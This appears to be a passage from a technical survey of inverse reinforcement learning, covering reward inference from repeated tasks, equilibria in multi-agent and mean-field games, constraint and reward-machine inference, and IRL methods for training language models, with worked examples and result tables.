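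*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who faces a sequence of tasks. In each task she maximises the sum of a known task reward $R_t(s)$ and her own reward $\theta(s)$, which is unknown to the learner, stays the same across tasks and lies between $-1$ and 1. If the learner can design the tasks, it can build an environment where she either stays in a state or leaves for a reference state worth zero. She stays if $\theta(s)+R_t(s)$ is positive, so her choice shows whether $\theta(s)$ is above or below $-R_t(s)$. The learner can then find $\theta(s)$ by binary search, adjusting $R_t(s)$ after each demonstration. Each demonstration shows her choice in every state, so seven are enough to determine the whole reward to within 0.01, however many states there are.

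Usually the learner can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues then have it propose a policy each time, and the person demonstrates only if the policy falls short by more than $\varepsilon$. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and plans with the one at its centre. Each correction rules out half the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the rest in a new, smaller one. With $d$ unknown rewards, the number of mistakes is at most

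$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 1,065 for $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. They also prove that any algorithm can be forced to make on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ mistakes.

This bound holds even if an adversary picks the tasks, but it limits only the total number of mistakes. A learner that has handled a thousand similar tasks correctly may still fail on the first unfamiliar one, and repeating a task may never identify the reward. The bound also depends on the person behaving optimally and noticing every serious mistake.

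*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) allows noisy demonstrators. The learner has a fixed set of environments and chooses where to request the next demonstration. The reward is linear in known features, with weights $\theta$, and the demonstrator follows the soft Bellman equation with a known noise level.

The method uses the curvature of an environment's optimal soft value, $\mathcal H_P(\theta)=\nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$, to measure how much the learner can find out about the reward there. For a single softmax choice with $\beta=1$, this curvature is the covariance of the features under the demonstrator's choices. If all the commuter's roads were free, the number of tolls would never vary, so the curvature in that direction would be zero and the learner could not tell from her trips how much she minds tolls.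 The learner first cycles through all the environments to estimate the reward roughly, then repeatedly picks the environment with the most curvature in directions where it has little information so far.

After $n$ rounds of $m$ demonstrations, the largest shortfall across the available environments shrinks in proportion to $1/(nm)$, up to logarithmic factors. The number of environments affects only the length of the initial cycle. This holds if that cycle takes at most half the rounds and $m$ is not too large. In an environment outside the set, there may be a further error that more demonstrations cannot remove, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal.

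Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated demonstrators who fit the model. The table gives the largest shortfall (times 100) over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In some training sets, the environments all differed from one another to a similar degree, while others mixed near-duplicates with outliers.

| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
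| Active choice after the cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments actively helped most when some were redundant. In a separate test with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. In both tests, the version without the initial cycle did best, but the guarantee doesn't cover that version. The last two rows weaken the case for IRL from a single environment, since the inferred reward transferred worse than a copied policy.

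The learner often chose mazes with no solution. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that she values all the reachable squares equally. The method has so far worked only on small problems with finitely many states.

### Behaviour as an equilibrium

When people respond to one another, each person's best action depends on what the others do. The observer therefore has to explain their behaviour as an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

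Suppose two players can each cooperate ($C$) or defect ($D$), and both defect. Write $u_i(a,b)$ for player $i$'s payoff when player 1 plays $a$ and player 2 plays $b$. If this is a Nash equilibrium, then

$$u_1(D,D)\ge u_1(C,D)\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2(D,D)\ge u_2(D,C).$$

The other four payoffs can be anything, so these two very different games both fit.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Game with no conflict |
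|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Only player 1 cooperates | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Only player 2 cooperates | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A mediator who enforced cooperation would raise both players' payoffs from 1 to 3 in the prisoner's dilemma, but lower them from 3 to 0 in the other game.

Watching for longer would not help, even if the players sometimes made mistakes. In both games, defecting gains a player 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. The games differ only by an amount that depends on the other player's action ($-3$ for cooperating, $+2$ for defecting). A player can't control that amount, so it never affects her choices, like the commuter's fixed parking fee. Her choices show how her own actions compare but not how much she gains or loses from what the other player does.

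Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the full set of rewards that fit an observed Nash equilibrium in games with many states. They show that the set contains games whose other equilibria differ from those of the true one. Requiring a reward to explain every equilibrium of the true game would shrink the set, but computing even one is intractable in general. They also propose judging a learned joint policy $\hat\pi$ by the most that any player could gain by changing only her own part of it,

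$$\max_i\max_{\pi_i}\big[V^i(\pi_i,\hat\pi_{-i})-V^i(\hat\pi)\big],$$

where $\hat\pi_{-i}$ is the policy of everyone except $i$. The usual comparison with the demonstrators' return doesn't work here, because different equilibria of one game can have different returns.

If the players make mistakes, assuming a Nash equilibrium leads us to misinterpret their behavior. Under that assumption, a player who cooperates one time in twenty must be exactly indifferent between her actions, just as assuming perfect optimality meant that all the commuter's routes had to be equally good.

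### Shared signals

A Nash equilibrium also assumes that players randomise independently. Suppose two neighbours alternate daily between the motorway and the back road, always taking different roads. Sharing a road would add $c$ minutes to each driver's trip, so their arrangement makes sense whenever the travel times on the empty roads differ by at most $c$ minutes. An analyst who assumes independent choices sees each driver use each road half the time and concludes that the empty roads are equally fast for them. The analyst would also predict that they meet on half of all days, but they never do.

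In a correlated equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light or the day of the week determines what each player should do, and nobody gains by doing otherwise. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) builds an inverse method on this idea. The method assumes that payoffs are linear in known features, and it measures regret, the amount a player would gain on average by switching from one action to another. It picks the joint distribution over actions with the highest entropy among those whose regret does not exceed that of the observed play under any payoff weights. The observed players therefore don't have to be in exact equilibrium. As with Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, the guarantee covers the predicted behaviour, not the payoffs.

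Computation is another obstacle, because payoff tables grow quickly as players are added. Twenty drivers with three routes have about 3.5 billion joint choices. But if a driver's cost depends only on her route and how many others take it, 60 numbers describe the whole game. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) studied such succinct games and, according to Freihaut and Ramponi, gave polynomial-time algorithms for coarse correlated equilibria, in which players decide whether to obey the signal before seeing it. The analyst must already know the game's structure, for example that only the number of drivers on a route matters. Inferring the structure too is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

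### Noisy players

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the softmax rule, given how the others behave on average. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two players' policies and $\lambda$ is the noise level, Freihaut and Ramponi show that player 1's behaviour satisfies

$$\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b)=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')\mid s,a].$$

The left-hand side of this equation averages over the other player's actions, so the equation can't determine the reward for each pair of actions. An exception is a zero-sum game in which the reward is the sum of one term for each player's action. Behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant, because one player's gain is the other's loss, so each player's choices reveal the term that the other's choices cannot.

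This equilibrium is unique only if players' choices are noisy enough, although Freihaut and Ramponi favour it partly because they take it to be unique. Suppose two hunters in a stag hunt earn 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare and nothing if they choose differently. With $\beta=4$, both almost always hunt stag in one equilibrium, while in another each hunts stag only 3% of the time.

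Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define an equilibrium that is always unique. It is the long-run distribution of the joint action that would result if the players revised their actions in turn, each drawing from a softmax given the others' current actions. Its exact likelihood is hard to compute, so they replace it with the product of each player's action probabilities given everyone else's actions. Their algorithm, MA-AIRL, then trains an AIRL discriminator for each player.

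*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared MA-AIRL with MA-GAIL, a multi-agent version of GAIL, using 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. When three simulated agents had to cover three landmarks together, the demonstrators scored $-43.2$, MA-AIRL $-47.5$, MA-GAIL $-52.8$ and random agents $-391.3$. In a game where one agent tried to keep another from a target, the rewards learned by MA-AIRL had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true rewards, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists many later methods based on these two algorithms, including versions designed for more agents.

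Assuming the wrong equilibrium can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the two hunters have settled into the hare equilibrium, and each hunts stag 3% of the time, independently of what the other does that day. An analyst who assumes Yu, Song and Ermon's equilibrium, where players react to each other's current actions, would infer that hunting stag pays 0.9 less than hunting hare even when the other hunter goes for stag, when it actually pays 3 more. The analyst would conclude that the hunters had no reason to coordinate, although coordinating would triple their earnings.

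### Large populations

The methods above need more data as the number of joint actions grows, and ten players with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state. Mean-field games avoid this by assuming that each player responds only to the distribution of the population over states. In a stationary mean-field equilibrium, every player's policy is optimal given that distribution, and the policy keeps the distribution unchanged. *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games* (2025) describes this equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium for an infinitely large population.

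In a mean-field game, an observer who can measure the population's distribution can treat it as fixed, so each person faces an ordinary MDP. This makes the inverse problem much easier. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the observed features and keep the observed distribution unchanged. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) applies the task variable described earlier to these games, to handle demonstrations that come from different rewards.

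Alkır and colleagues tested their method on a simulated malware outbreak. Each computer has an infection severity $x$ between 0 and 0.9, which tends to worsen until its owner pays for a repair. The owner's reward is

$$-0.1\,x-x\,\bar x-0.4\times\text{repair},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average severity in the population and repair is 1 if she repairs and 0 otherwise. At equilibrium $\bar x=0.317$, and owners repair once severity reaches 0.5. The recovered policy did nearly the same, with its largest error at that threshold, where it repaired 86% of the time instead of always.

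The match does little to identify the reward. Since $\bar x$ is constant at equilibrium, the first two terms are proportional to each other, and the data determine at most their sum, $-0.417x$. A reward that ignores other people's infections therefore fits equally well. But if a public campaign cut average severity to 0.1, the true penalty per unit of severity would fall to 0.2, while the penalty under the alternative reward would stay at 0.417, and that reward would predict too many repairs. Data from a second population with a different average would separate the two terms.

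The method also assumes that the population has reached a steady state. During a growing outbreak, owners may repair early because they expect infections to rise, and fitting a stationary model would then overestimate how much they dislike infection. Alkır and colleagues assume the population statistics are known exactly and leave the effects of limited data to future work.

A mean-field model can also include concern for others explicitly. *Inverse Learning of the Altruism and Cost Level* (2026) gives conditions under which equilibrium behaviour determines both how costly people find their work and how altruistic they are. These results depend on the model's assumptions about how costs and altruism affect people's decisions, and the paper doesn't provide finite-sample guarantees.

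## Learning constraints and history-dependent tasks

The rewards in earlier sections let one feature make up for another, so a large enough saving in time could justify any toll. Such rewards describe rule-following badly, because a driver who obeys a "no entry" sign will usually obey it however late she is.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for such rules. The analyst usually knows the reward $r$ and wants to find what the demonstrator treats as forbidden. The model assumes that she solves

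$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected discounted sum of an unknown cost $c(s,a)\ge0$ and $b$ is a budget. A positive budget allows occasional violations and gives a soft constraint. With a budget of zero she never takes an action that has a cost, which is a hard constraint. Most of the methods below look for hard constraints.

### The road she never takes

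Suppose a free road also leads to the commuter's office in 15 minutes, and none of her ten trips used it. Under the weights fitted to her three usual routes, she would take it 61.5% of the time. The probability of ten trips without it is $0.385^{10}$, or about 7 in 100,000. A rule forbidding the road raises this probability to 1, which makes her record about 14,000 times as likely.

That figure depends on knowing the reward beforehand. Suppose the analyst instead estimates the weights from the same ten trips, with all four roads open and no rule. The best fit is $w_1=-0.20$ and $w_2=-1.33$, which would mean the driver enjoys long drives and tolls. These weights are implausible, but they fit well enough that the record is only about 17 times as likely under the rule and the original weights as it is under the fitted weights with no rule.

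### A greedy search for rules

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this calculation into an algorithm. They use the maximum entropy likelihood but restrict it to trajectories that obey a set of rules $C$:

$$P(D\mid C)=\prod_{\tau\in D}\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z(C)}\quad\text{if every demonstration obeys }C,\text{ and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

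Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\tau)}$ over the permitted trajectories. The rules don't affect the numerators, so the best set is the one that removes the most probability without ruling out a demonstration. With no limit on its size, it would forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one rule at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature:

1. Under the rules found so far, compute the probability that a trajectory contains each state, action or feature at least once.
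2. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Pick the remaining candidate with the highest probability.
4. If forbidding it would lower the KL divergence of the demonstrations from the model by less than a threshold, stop. Otherwise add the rule and return to step 1.

Finding the best combination of rules is NP-hard, but after $i$ rounds, the greedy set removes at least a fraction $1-\big(\tfrac{i-1}{i}\big)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ rules would remove. This bound is 75% for two rules and never falls below 63%.

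On a 9×9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm found forbidden features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already learned a reward from people crossing the empty space, and the algorithm then detected an obstacle in the middle, along with three false constraints.

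A weakness of the stopping rule is that it uses the average gain per demonstration, regardless of how many demonstrations there are. Suppose the analyst has seen the commuter make one trip, on the motorway. The model gives the back road a 40% share, so forbidding it gains $-\log0.6\approx0.51$, well above the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used. The algorithm would forbid the back road, and then the scenic road, after a single day's evidence. Scobee and Sastry found more false constraints when there were few demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that penalizes each added constraint. Subtracting that penalty from the total log-likelihood, rather than the average, would help, because forbidding the back road after one trip would still gain only 0.51, while forbidding the 15-minute road after the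 ten trips that avoid it would gain 9.6.

The method also assumes deterministic transitions and demonstrations that never break a rule. If the commuter takes the free road once by mistake, the algorithm can no longer infer that the road is forbidden.

### Constraints as neural networks

A robot with continuous states has too many candidate rules to list. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ whose output is near 1 for permitted actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. The gradient of the average log-likelihood is

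$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the best noisy policy under the current constraint. This is the maximum entropy gradient with $\log\zeta_\theta$ as an extra reward, and that reward falls towards minus infinity as an action becomes forbidden. A regulariser pulls $\zeta_\theta$ towards 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible. Training a constrained policy is slow, so the algorithm updates the network several times on each batch of trajectories, using importance weights to correct for the old policy.

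In the first test, an agent was supposed to drive clockwise around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a coin tile. An agent trained on the points alone stepped back and forth on one tile, which the learned constraint prevented. In two other tests, simulated robots had to stay out of a region behind their starting point. A version of GAIL that also knew the reward did as well as the constraint-learning method in all three tests.

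The two methods differed when Anwar and colleagues transferred the constraints learned from the ant robot to a simpler robot and to an ant with two disabled legs. The new robots matched the demonstrator's performance when they used the constraints from Anwar and colleagues' own method. Robots using the GAIL version's constraints broke no rules but received less reward than robots that ignored the rules, which suggests that the GAIL version had forbidden far too much.

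### Using ordinary IRL

Constrained methods usually solve three nested problems, choosing a cost $c$, then a penalty weight $\lambda$ large enough to enforce it, then a policy for the reward $r-\lambda c$. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choosing $\lambda$ separately is unnecessary if the set of candidate costs includes every positive multiple of each cost. A cost of 2 with a weight of 3 gives the same penalty as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1, so the algorithm can learn the product $\lambda c$ directly. The problem then becomes ordinary IRL with part of the reward already known.

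A network whose output lies between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition. Hugessen and colleagues therefore let the cost grow beyond 1 and penalise its square on the demonstrator's state-action pairs, where it should be zero. They also estimate the values of the reward and the cost separately, and periodically reset part of the cost's value network because the cost keeps changing.

Hugessen and colleagues compared their method with an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay out of part of the space. Their method earned more reward before the first violation and usually had fewer episodes with violations. Most of the gain over their simplest version came from the penalty on squared costs. The two methods also used different reinforcement learning algorithms (soft actor-critic for theirs, PPO for the other), and results varied widely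 between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that ordinary IRL can compete with the constrained methods.

The learned cost still needs a new weight for each new task. A penalty just large enough to keep the commuter off the free road on a normal day would be too small if every other road were blocked for an hour.

### Several tasks, one set of rules

With demonstrations of only one task, it is hard to tell whether a behaviour is absent because it was forbidden or because it was unhelpful. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of several tasks with different known rewards but the same rules. For example, the commuter may never take the road past the swimming pool on her way to work, but if she takes it to the pool on Saturdays, that road isn't forbidden.

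Their method alternates between two steps. It trains one policy per task under the current constraint, with a separate penalty weight for each task. It then looks for a constraint that the learned policies violate more than the demonstrators do, in total across all tasks.

They tested it on a simulated ant in a maze whose walls the ant could walk through for a penalty. The learner inferred false walls from the demonstrations of one task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered almost the whole maze. The test covered only the ten tasks used in training, though an accurate map of the walls should help with others.

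Kim and colleagues show that a constraint can be identified exactly from as many sufficiently different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, provided the constraint limits each one. For a 10×10 grid with four actions, that means 400 demonstrators. The researchers consider this unrealistic and prove a weaker guarantee that, with enough randomly drawn tasks, the learner will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average. A learner that actively gathers demonstrations may need fewer. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) tests such a method on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm.

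The demonstrators may also want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, May 2026) combines the greedy search with the expectation-maximisation method for separating drivers who share a car. Each group of demonstrators gets its own reward, and all groups share the same constraints. On a 5×5 grid where some demonstrators liked grass and others liked rocks, the mean squared error in the recovered constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier greedy method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' network.

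Separating the groups contributed little to this. Over 50 runs, the error was 0.0267 with a single reward for everyone and 0.0233 with two groups, and both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs. The method also forbade some harmless squares that nobody had visited. Shah and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, the method classifies squares the demonstrators merely disliked as walls.

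### A rule or a strong dislike

A hard constraint is the limit of a penalty as it grows, so a strong enough dislike can always match its effect on a finite record. The table shows this for the 15-minute road, with the commuter's dislike of it measured in minutes of driving.

| Her attitude to the free road | Chance that ten trips avoid it | Its share of trips if every other road takes an hour longer |
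|---|---|---|
| No dislike | 0.007% | 99.8% |
| Dislike worth 15 minutes | 3.5% | 99% |
| Dislike worth 30 minutes | 39% | 96% |
| Dislike worth 60 minutes | 94% | 62% |
| Forbidden | 100% | 0% |

Ten ordinary trips on which a driver avoids a road are good evidence against a weak dislike of it, but they barely distinguish a strong dislike from a rule against using it. A day with hour-long delays on every other road is much more informative. A driver who would accept 30 extra minutes to avoid the road will almost certainly take it that day, while one who obeys a rule will not. An analyst who can't arrange such a day can look for one in the records, such as the day of a strike or a flood. If the demonstrator was never under pressure to break the supposed rule, the data can't show whether it was a rule or a strong dislike.

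They also provide almost no evidence about a rule against something she wouldn't do anyway. If the free road took 90 minutes, she would use it on about one trip in 640 even without a ban, so a ban would make the ten trips only 1.6% more likely.

Even a rule that a driver never breaks can have several explanations. If she never uses a certain road, it may be closed to everyone, she may have promised not to use it, or she may not know it exists. Records of other people's trips would help, since only a closure applies to other drivers too, and a single car on the road rules out a general closure.

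### Tasks that need memory

Some tasks require steps to be done in a particular order. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a key room on the left and a locked door on the right, and must fetch the key and then open the door. A demonstrator turns left on her first visit to the hall and right on her second.

If the recorded state is only her position, no reward on states and actions can explain this. With no deadline, turning left has the same value on both visits, so an agent that prefers left the first time must prefer it the second time too. Because she turns left and right equally often, maximum entropy IRL would infer a reward that makes her indifferent between them. An agent trained on that reward would go straight to the locked door half the time, and would make one trip to the key room and then one to the door only a quarter of the time.

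One solution is to replace the reward with a logical specification, a condition that a whole trajectory either meets or fails. Scobee and Sastry describe a 2018 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues that uses maximum entropy to calculate the posterior probability of each candidate specification. Specifications can express the order of events and are easy to combine, as in "avoid the obstacles and reach the goal".

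Under the likelihood used for constraints, the data can favour one specification over another. Suppose that in each of five demonstrations, the demonstrator makes two visits from the hall, first to the key and then to the door. An agent with no goal would choose a room at random for each visit, so the four possible sequences would be equally likely. If the demonstrator is equally likely to choose any sequence that meets her specification, the candidate specifications compare as follows.

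| Specification | Sequences that meet it | Probability of the five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the door | 3 of 4 | 1 in 243 |
| Visit both rooms | 2 of 4 | 1 in 32 |
| Visit the key room, then the door | 1 of 4 | 1 |

The ordered specification wins, but so would any other that allowed only what she did, down to irrelevant details such as which foot she started on. This is the same problem as forbidding everything unseen, and it needs a similar remedy, such as a prior that favours short specifications.

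### Inferring a reward machine

A reward machine stores the necessary memory in a small automaton. As *FORM* (2025) defines it, the machine has a few states of its own and moves between them when certain events occur, such as picking up a key. Each move can carry a reward. For the key and the door, the machine is:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Reach the key | Has key | 0 |
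| No key | Reach the door | No key | 0 |
| Has key | Reach the key | Has key | 0 |
| Has key | Reach the door | Finished | 1 |

The agent plans over pairs of a position and a machine state. "In the hall without the key" and "in the hall with the key" are different states, so the agent can prefer a different turn in each, and ordinary IRL applies again.

If the machine is unknown, differences in behaviour show where it needs memory. A search can use them as follows:

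1. List the histories of events in the demonstrations, and the choices made at each position after each history.
2. Mark two histories as incompatible if the demonstrator chose differently at the same position after them.
3. Try to sort the histories into one group, then two, and so on, until no group contains an incompatible pair and each event always leads from one group to the same next group.
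4. Treat the groups as machine states, and infer the rewards with IRL over pairs of position and group.

In the example, the demonstrator turns left in the hall before any event has occurred, but turns right there after reaching the key. The two histories are incompatible, so the machine needs at least two states before it finishes. Reaching the key moves the machine from the first state to the second, and reaching the door then ends the task. The second row of the table is a guess because nobody tried the door first. Touching it without the key might set off an alarm and end the task in failure.

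The number of possible machines also grows quickly. With three states and two events, there are 729 ways to fill in the transitions, and with five states and four events, there are about 95 trillion. *FORM* notes that learning soon becomes infeasible as states and events are added.

In much of the work on learning reward machines, the agent observes rewards while it acts, which makes the problem easier than IRL. Even then, *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes earlier approaches as fragile when the rewards are noisy. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn the machine from states and the demonstrator's policy, without rewards, machine states or event labels. They establish what trajectory data are sufficient, and extend the method to request continuations of particular trajectories. In the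 key example, it would be useful to request a demonstration of what happens after the agent touches the door first.

Shehab and colleagues demonstrate the method on several grid worlds. Human demonstrations would be harder to learn from, because the learner would have to estimate the policy from a limited number of noisy choices. If someone turns left seven times out of ten after one history and four times out of ten after another, the difference could easily be chance, and treating it as evidence of memory would add a machine state that the task doesn't need.

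## Inverse reinforcement learning for language models

A reward machine adds memory to the state of an MDP. Text generation does not need this extra memory, because the state can hold everything written so far.

### Text as a Markov decision process

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, and the action is the next token $y_t$. The transition appends that token, so it is known and deterministic. The model is the policy $\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, and a response written by a person or a stronger model is a demonstration.

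Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual way to train a model on example responses, maximises $\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ over the demonstrations. This is behavioural cloning, and it has the usual weakness that the model trains on the demonstrator's text but later has to continue its own. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the bound on cloning's regret grows with the square of the horizon, which here is the length of the response.

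Trying out a policy is easy because sampling from the model requires no robot or simulator and can start from any partial text. Improving the policy for each new reward still takes reinforcement learning, so most methods alternate small updates to the reward and the policy.

Because the transitions are deterministic, the trajectory and causal forms of maximum entropy coincide, and a response's probability depends only on its total reward. Demonstrations therefore provide little information about the rewards of individual tokens. Suppose one reward function gives 1 at the end of a correct solution, while another gives 1 at the first token of every solution and subtracts 1 at the end of a wrong one. Both give each solution the same total, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. AIRL's theorem doesn't help because its linking condition fails. The condition links two partial texts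 only if they are identical except for their last token.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known form of reward learning for language models, learns a reward from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. It applies the softmax choice rule to the rewards of the two responses, which gives the same likelihood as T-REX's ranking loss. Demonstrations include only good responses, so methods that learn from them usually contrast them with the model's own attempts.

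Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the update. Training usually penalises the policy's KL divergence from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with strength $\alpha$. The best policy for a reward $r$ is then

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}}{Z(x)},$$

and the gradient of the demonstrations' average log-likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is

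$$\frac1\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}[\nabla r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[\nabla r]\Big).$$

This is the maximum entropy gradient again. On any fixed dataset, IRL with an unrestricted reward has no advantage over cloning, so any gain over SFT must come from restricting the reward or training on the model's own samples.

### From fine-tuning data to discriminators

Three papers from 2024 applied these ideas to modern language models. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* proposed learning a reward from the human demonstrations that developers already use for fine-tuning. According to Cai and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar trained a classifier on demonstrations and used it to pick the best of several sampled responses, without training a policy and reward together. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reworked IQ-Learn so that it can move gradually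 between SFT and IRL. Its gains were strongest in the trade-off between task performance and response diversity.

Later work trained the reward and the policy against each other, as GAIL does. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5-Chat as the demonstrator. They collected its responses to 200,000 prompts and trained smaller models against a discriminator that learned to score GPT-5-Chat's response above the smaller model's. GPT-4o graded the models' responses. On held-out chat prompts, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after adversarial training. On instructions from a different source, SFT lowered the score from 49.1 to 48.2, while adversarial training raised it to 50.4.

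These differences are small, and the grader may be too coarse to measure the remaining gap between student and teacher. It scored a 14-billion-parameter student above its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which received only 51.7 on the chat prompts. Human annotators gave clearer support, preferring the adversarially trained model on more than half of the prompts in almost every comparison.

A discriminator's score is a poor measure of what the demonstrator values. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the score depends on which student responses the discriminator trained against. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) instead learn an explicit reward over a small set of response features, which is easier for a person to inspect. They report improvements from choosing among sampled responses and from reinforcement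 learning.

### Reasoning without an answer checker

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known result. Many tasks have expert answers but no such check. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on those answers doesn't teach the reasoning behind them, and computing an answer's exact likelihood requires summing over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. A reward on the final answer avoids that sum, because the model can sample its own reasoning and learn from the resulting answer's score.

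Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, uses one language model both as the policy and as a critic:

1. Sample the policy's answers to a question.
2. Pair each with the expert's answer, and have the critic reason about which is the expert's or declare a tie.
3. Reward the critic for picking the expert's answer and the policy when the critic picks the policy's. Both get part of the reward for a tie.
4. Update the shared model on both roles and return to step 1. Half of the critic's pairs come from earlier rounds, so that old tricks do not start working again.

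The tie option matters most once the policy is good. In one of the settings tested on mathematics problems, the critic received a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie. A critic that can't tell the answers apart averages only 0.5 by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie, which makes the policy's reward steadier.

In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) instead reward the reasoning itself. They use a critic that classifies tokens and take its log-odds as the reward, as in AIRL. The positive examples are expert solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberate errors added.

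*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, October 2026) uses a separate judge that can be much larger than the policy. The judge receives only the question and the answer, and the policy's reward is the judge's estimated probability that the answer is a reference answer.

The table compares these methods with SFT and with training on verified answers. Each figure is the percentage of answers that are correct or, for Countdown-Code, the percentage of the maximum reward. The results from Fanconi and colleagues are for the version that scores only the last token, and those from Bou and colleagues are for the largest judge listed for each task.

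| Task | Source | SFT | Learned critic | Verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7B model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), Qwen2.5-7B | Fanconi and colleagues | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects), Llama3.1-8B | Fanconi and colleagues | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
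| Four-digit multiplication | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Countdown-Code | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Molecular formulas | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

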